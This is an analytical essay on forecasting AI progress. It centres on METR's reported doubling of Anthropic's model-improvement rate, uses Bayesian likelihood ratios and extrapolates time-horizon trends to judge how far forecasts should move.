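Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament underestimated AI benchmark scores and slightly overestimated economic measures. This gives some support to the idea that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what it will do to society. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said something similar, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

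The revenue figures are strong evidence against it. AI Digest's respondents were among the people most bullish on AI, but they forecast only about half of the actual revenue for 2025. Superforecasters then underestimated revenue for 2026. Companies and individuals were evidently willing to pay for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, even if some were only experimenting.

Most forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used at work by the end of 2025 but overestimated how fast its use would grow. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%. The institute had told the panel that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, so they were expecting use to double. The economists who produced the 2% figure later revised it to about 4.1%, and on that estimate use rose by about 40%.

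The overestimates were mostly about how others would react to AI. AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* expected more public concern than there was, and *AI 2027* also expected a stronger reaction from the Chinese government. These forecasters thought about AI every day and may have assumed that others would soon do the same. Economists and the public didn't make the same mistake about jobs and growth, so it doesn't reflect a general tendency to overestimate social effects.

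Fast revenue growth and small economic effects are also compatible for now. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, some of it from abroad, while American output is a little over $30 trillion. Revenue equal to a third of one percent of GDP could be growing at a record rate without visibly affecting national statistics. If it quadrupled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $1.7 trillion, or more than 5% of GDP, and be hard to miss. If growth slowed to 30% a year, revenue would be only about 0.6% of GDP after two years.

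## How far new evidence should move a forecast of rapid AI progress

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the main reason was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts for AI systems that outperform the best human researchers to 2027. Whether that was reasonable depends on how good the evidence is and what each forecaster believed before seeing it.

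### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

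The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged the factor to be about two, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The statistical interval mostly reflects scatter around the fitted lines. METR's range is wider because it is also unclear which lines to fit. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

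Acceleration here is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as an error in the recent one. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was a third higher than the rate estimated from the scores, the same year of progress is an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high, including an unusually low rate in 2023–2025 and the AECI's concentration on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

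The choice of tests may matter too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that require a model to act on its own, while Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is a worse measure of AI in general but a better measure of whether AI can speed up AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments.

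Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because it relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

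#### How much of it was due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long.

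That argument is plausible, but readers can't check it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). He may well be right, but the public evidence for the 80% figure is mainly that most of METR's staff came to believe it after seeing the data. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

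Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

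People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports the results of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had raised it by 19%. Machine-learning experts and economists had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

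Those programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the staff's 12 to 8, so it can't fully account for their answers. But nobody knows whether people exaggerate by the same factor when the tools are much better and are made by their own employer.

### What a doubling would require of researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress is more impressive than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument is that models improve through more training compute and through better methods, and AI research speeds up only the second. Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from compute. If overall progress is now a times as fast while compute grows at its old rate,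 methods must be improving

(a − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast as before. For a doubling, this is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra gives.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a standard economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

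She notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because squaring also magnifies the uncertainty. With c at 0.4, an overall acceleration of 1.3 times requires about 2 times the labour, one of 2 times requires 7 times, and one of 3 times requires 19 times. METR would not be surprised by any of these accelerations, so a poll result of 3 or 15 instead of 12 would have seemed to fit as well.

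### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate (roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its computer model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026.

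The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

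They estimate that AI's speed-up of research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although they had graded events up to August at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The two results are compatible because the August grade combined many measures, while the new estimate covers only the research speed-up.

#### Later, then earlier

The group has reversed direction before. The table compares Kokotajlo's dates with the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system.

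| | Kokotajlo | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2028, for AGI | about 2031 |
| Late 2025 | around 2030, for AGI | about 2033 |
| Summer 2026 | November 2027, for automated coding; end of 2028, for a superhuman AI researcher | October 2032 |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | – |

(The summer figure for Metaculus comes from the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July, so it can't reflect METR's report.)

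Kokotajlo changed the milestones he was forecasting, so his dates aren't directly comparable. But his forecast dates clearly moved later during 2025 and then earlier by more than Metaculus's did. A median of nearly two thousand forecasters usually moves less than one person's view because some of them react late or not at all. This makes the median less likely to overreact, but also slow to move when new evidence justifies a change.

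A forecaster who moves a predicted date later and then earlier may be responding correctly to slow months followed by fast ones. Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement can't show whether Kokotajlo's revisions were correct in this way, because the milestones he was forecasting changed.

#### A model that was surprised

Lifland and colleagues reach their new dates by extrapolating several trends. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027. Extending the staff's reported productivity gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's chart of the share of its research led by AI gives late 2027. Anthropic reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but it used its own models to do the rating.

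These estimates are not independent, because they rest largely on what Anthropic has measured or its staff have said about a single year of work at one company. If that evidence is exaggerated, all the dates will be too early.

They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining futures usually had slower growth.

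This method is reasonable if the model is basically sound. But the futures that pass the filter are among the model's most extreme, and having to filter so severely suggests that something in the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault and reached no firm conclusion. The filter also treats the 1.7 as a fact, although it is a guess about causes multiplied by an uncertain measurement.

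### Updating by likelihood ratio

The surprise of a forecaster who gave an event less than 4% doesn't by itself tell us how far to move. What matters is how much more likely the evidence was under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule states this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if fast) / P(evidence if slow)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster, Maya, gives a 25% chance to fast progress, in which AI is already greatly speeding up AI research, and 75% to slow progress, in which it helps only a little. She thinks a report like METR's had a 30% chance of appearing if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow, so the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 4, or 7.5. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 3 by 7.5 gives new odds of 2.5 to 1, which raises her probability of fast progress to 71%. All her numbers are invented,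 and her 4% is not the AI Futures figure, which comes from a model that already expected quite fast progress.

Maya then considers that the earlier rate might be unusually low, or that the index might overrate recent models. She estimates a one-in-six chance that such errors would have produced a report like this at any true rate of progress. If progress is slow, the probability of seeing the report rises from 4% to 20% (4% plus a sixth of the remaining 96%). If progress is fast, the same correction raises it from 30% to about 40%. The likelihood ratio is now only about 2, so the report raises Maya's probability of fast progress from 25% to 40%.

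Once she allowed for measurement error, the report became more likely under both hypotheses, but this mattered far more under slow progress, where she had thought such a report would be rare. When an event is rare, errors can easily outnumber real cases, which is why most of the rupture alarms were false even though the alarm was fairly accurate. If she thinks an error of this kind is even moderately likely, a very surprising report can change her forecast only moderately.

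People who agree about the evidence can still end up far apart.

| Probability of fast progress before the report | After, if the likelihood ratio is 7.5 | After, if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% | 67% |

A sceptic who raises his probability of fast AI progress from 5% to 28% after reading a report has changed his mind a great deal, even though he still thinks it unlikely. Someone who goes from 50% to 67% has moved less but will sound much more alarmed. It is hard to tell from their conclusions alone which of them is taking the report more seriously.

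### Was the report news?

Mowshowitz objects to the sudden change in forecasts because much of the evidence was already public. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with its Opus 5.5 model. In a similar document for Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models. Mowshowitz himself updated only slightly. He thinks people who updated a lot were probably right to do so, but that this shows they had been wrong before.

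In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he wrote that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

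Public estimates from people close to the field were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the announcement of Mythos, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times faster. Research engineering is only one kind of work, so overall progress would speed up by less. Mowshowitz says the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

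Suppose all the evidence together, including METR's report, has a likelihood ratio of 7.5, and Anthropic's two documents account for a factor of 3. Maya should have gone from 25% to 50% when she read the documents in September, and then to 71% in November. If she ignored them in September, going from 25% to 71% in November is correct but late. If she moved to 50% in September and then multiplied her odds by 7.5 in November, she would count the documents twice and reach 88%.

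Despite this objection, METR's report still adds evidence, in large part by making Anthropic's earlier figures more credible. Anthropic's documents were a company's statements about itself, so a reader might reasonably have given them a likelihood ratio near 1. METR, an outside group, saw the underlying data, tried other ways of analysing them and made its own judgement about the cause.

Others never believed the company's figures. Early in 2026, in a discussion posted by wunan on LessWrong, a commenter rejected the uplift Anthropic's staff were then reporting, a median of about two times for heavy users, and cited METR's 2025 trial. Disbelief was reasonable when self-reports were the main evidence, but it is harder to defend now that the index has also accelerated. A sceptic can still object that the index comes from Anthropic and that the best evidence for a causal link is not public.

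Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, similarly complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Secrecy alone is no reason to think the verdict is false, but it limits the likelihood ratio because readers can't rule out errors that the missing pages might reveal. If Anthropic publishes the analysis McCandlish has promised, a forecaster who now uses a ratio of 2 should be ready to revise the forecast again, in either direction.

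### How much of the past to extend

A forecaster who accepts that progress has accelerated still has to decide how far back to start the trend they extrapolate. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time for AI time horizons of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Time horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year if the trend since 2024 continued, but only about 3.6-fold if the trend since 2019 did.

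METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, according to Understanding AI. The table extends each trend from there, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Reaches a month | Reaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 | November 2027 |
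| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 | January 2030 |

By comparison, a 20% error in the starting figure would move these dates by only one to two months. METR corrected some estimates by about 20% in March 2026.

In 2025, when the published doubling time was seven months, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. People now commonly use METR's data to support those forecasts, after adding another year of models and measuring the trend from a later starting point.

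Past cost data for other technologies favour forecasting from a long record. But *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. A break that appears in two measures at the same time is less likely to be an accident of one test, although the two measures include many of the same models. *METR Time Horizons* also describes a third possibility, in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. A forecaster can give each possibility some probability, which will produce a wide range of dates that reflects the uncertainty.

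The evidence for the new acceleration covers a much shorter period, about one year of Anthropic's scores. If that year counts as a single past change, the error formula for cost trends implies that two-thirds of the expected squared error in a two-year forecast comes from misjudging the underlying rate of progress. The formula assumes that this rate is stable, but people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it will rise, and those who expect bottlenecks think it will fall.

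#### The end of the ruler

METR's tests are too short for time horizons to be a useful independent check on the AECI. Every date in the table is for a time horizon far beyond the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. Estimates were already imprecise at shorter horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was under five hours, but the upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. According to The Decoder, the test's most notable weakness is its small number of samples, only 14.

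METR also designs the tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can usually check. The AECI has much the same limitation. If both measures rose quickly, that would be strong evidence that AI was improving at tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about its progress on projects where people disagree about the goal and discover halfway through that they need something else.

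### Whose forecasts deserve weight

The case is an unusually good test of whether to trust insiders, because we can compare what a company told the public with what it knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2. It reportedly thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

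A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has made it a threshold for stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public document understated the acceleration overall.

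The insiders did have better information, but their public statement conveyed only part of it. Their incentives also conflict, because a company about to sell shares may want to appear to be improving quickly, but crossing the threshold would commit it to expensive measures to prevent theft and monitor its own AI. Outsiders would do better to ask for access like METR's than to guess how far to adjust the insiders' statement up or down.

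If METR's figure of 1.7 is right, even outsiders who study AI research for a living expected too little acceleration. METR's own team had not expected much, and the AI Futures Project was surprised too, despite its reputation for alarming forecasts. We know how surprised the project was only because it had published a probability, which few of its critics had done. It deserves credit for publishing one, but its forecast should score badly if the 1.7 holds up. Even then, having been too cautious in August would not be a reason to believe its model in November.

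These misses are probably one surprise, since all of these people were judging the same few companies from the same public data.

#### AI systems as forecasters

Someone who distrusts both insiders and outsiders could ask an AI system, an option now worth considering for ordinary questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, while the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, and the remaining dispute is whether the comparison was fair.

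Many of the benchmark's questions are about whether a share price, an economic statistic or some other regularly published figure will be higher on a certain date. Others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. An AI system can answer thousands of them, so its calibration on such questions is now better established than most people's.

That skill should help with near-term questions about AI, such as the best score on a benchmark next March. It is much weaker evidence that an AI system can predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, for the same reasons that a superforecaster's record on elections is. An AI system hasn't seen Anthropic's redacted data either. A hundred answers from one system aren't independent, because they come from the same training, and answers from different companies' systems aren't fully independent because those systems learn from much of the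 same text.

AI systems that make forecasts could be most useful for checking whether a forecast is consistent. They can quickly produce probabilities for many dates and related milestones, and update them each time a new model comes out. A human forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could then see what her forecast implies about next spring's benchmark scores, and find out within months whether the implied scores were wrong.

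### Evidence of capability and evidence of social change

METR's report is about how quickly one company's models are improving, and contains very little evidence about how quickly hospitals, law firms or schools will change. Anthropic staff told METR that even at their company, AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

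Anthropic is also about the easiest place to put AI to use. Its staff know the models better than anyone, they can use versions that nobody else has, and much of their work is code that a computer can test. If AI has made researchers at Anthropic ten times as productive, that is evidence of what is possible under very favourable conditions, but not of how soon AI will change jobs like nursing.

Better models still make large social effects more likely, and we can calculate by how much. Imagine that Maya gives a 30% chance of a large effect on employment by 2030 if AI progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Before METR's report, when she gave fast progress a 25% chance, her overall probability of a large effect was

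0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

If the report raises her probability of fast progress in AI research to 71%, her employment forecast rises to 24%. If her doubts about measurement keep that probability at 40%, her employment forecast is 18%. A 31-point difference in the first forecast therefore changes the second by only 6 points.

Someone who sees an 80% chance that fast progress would transform employment by 2030, rather than Maya's 30%, should move their forecast much further, from 28% to 60%. That person and Maya may agree on every figure in METR's report, so more measurements of Anthropic's models won't settle their disagreement. Evidence from employers might, for example if firms that adopt the new models early start to hire fewer people than similar firms that haven't adopted them.
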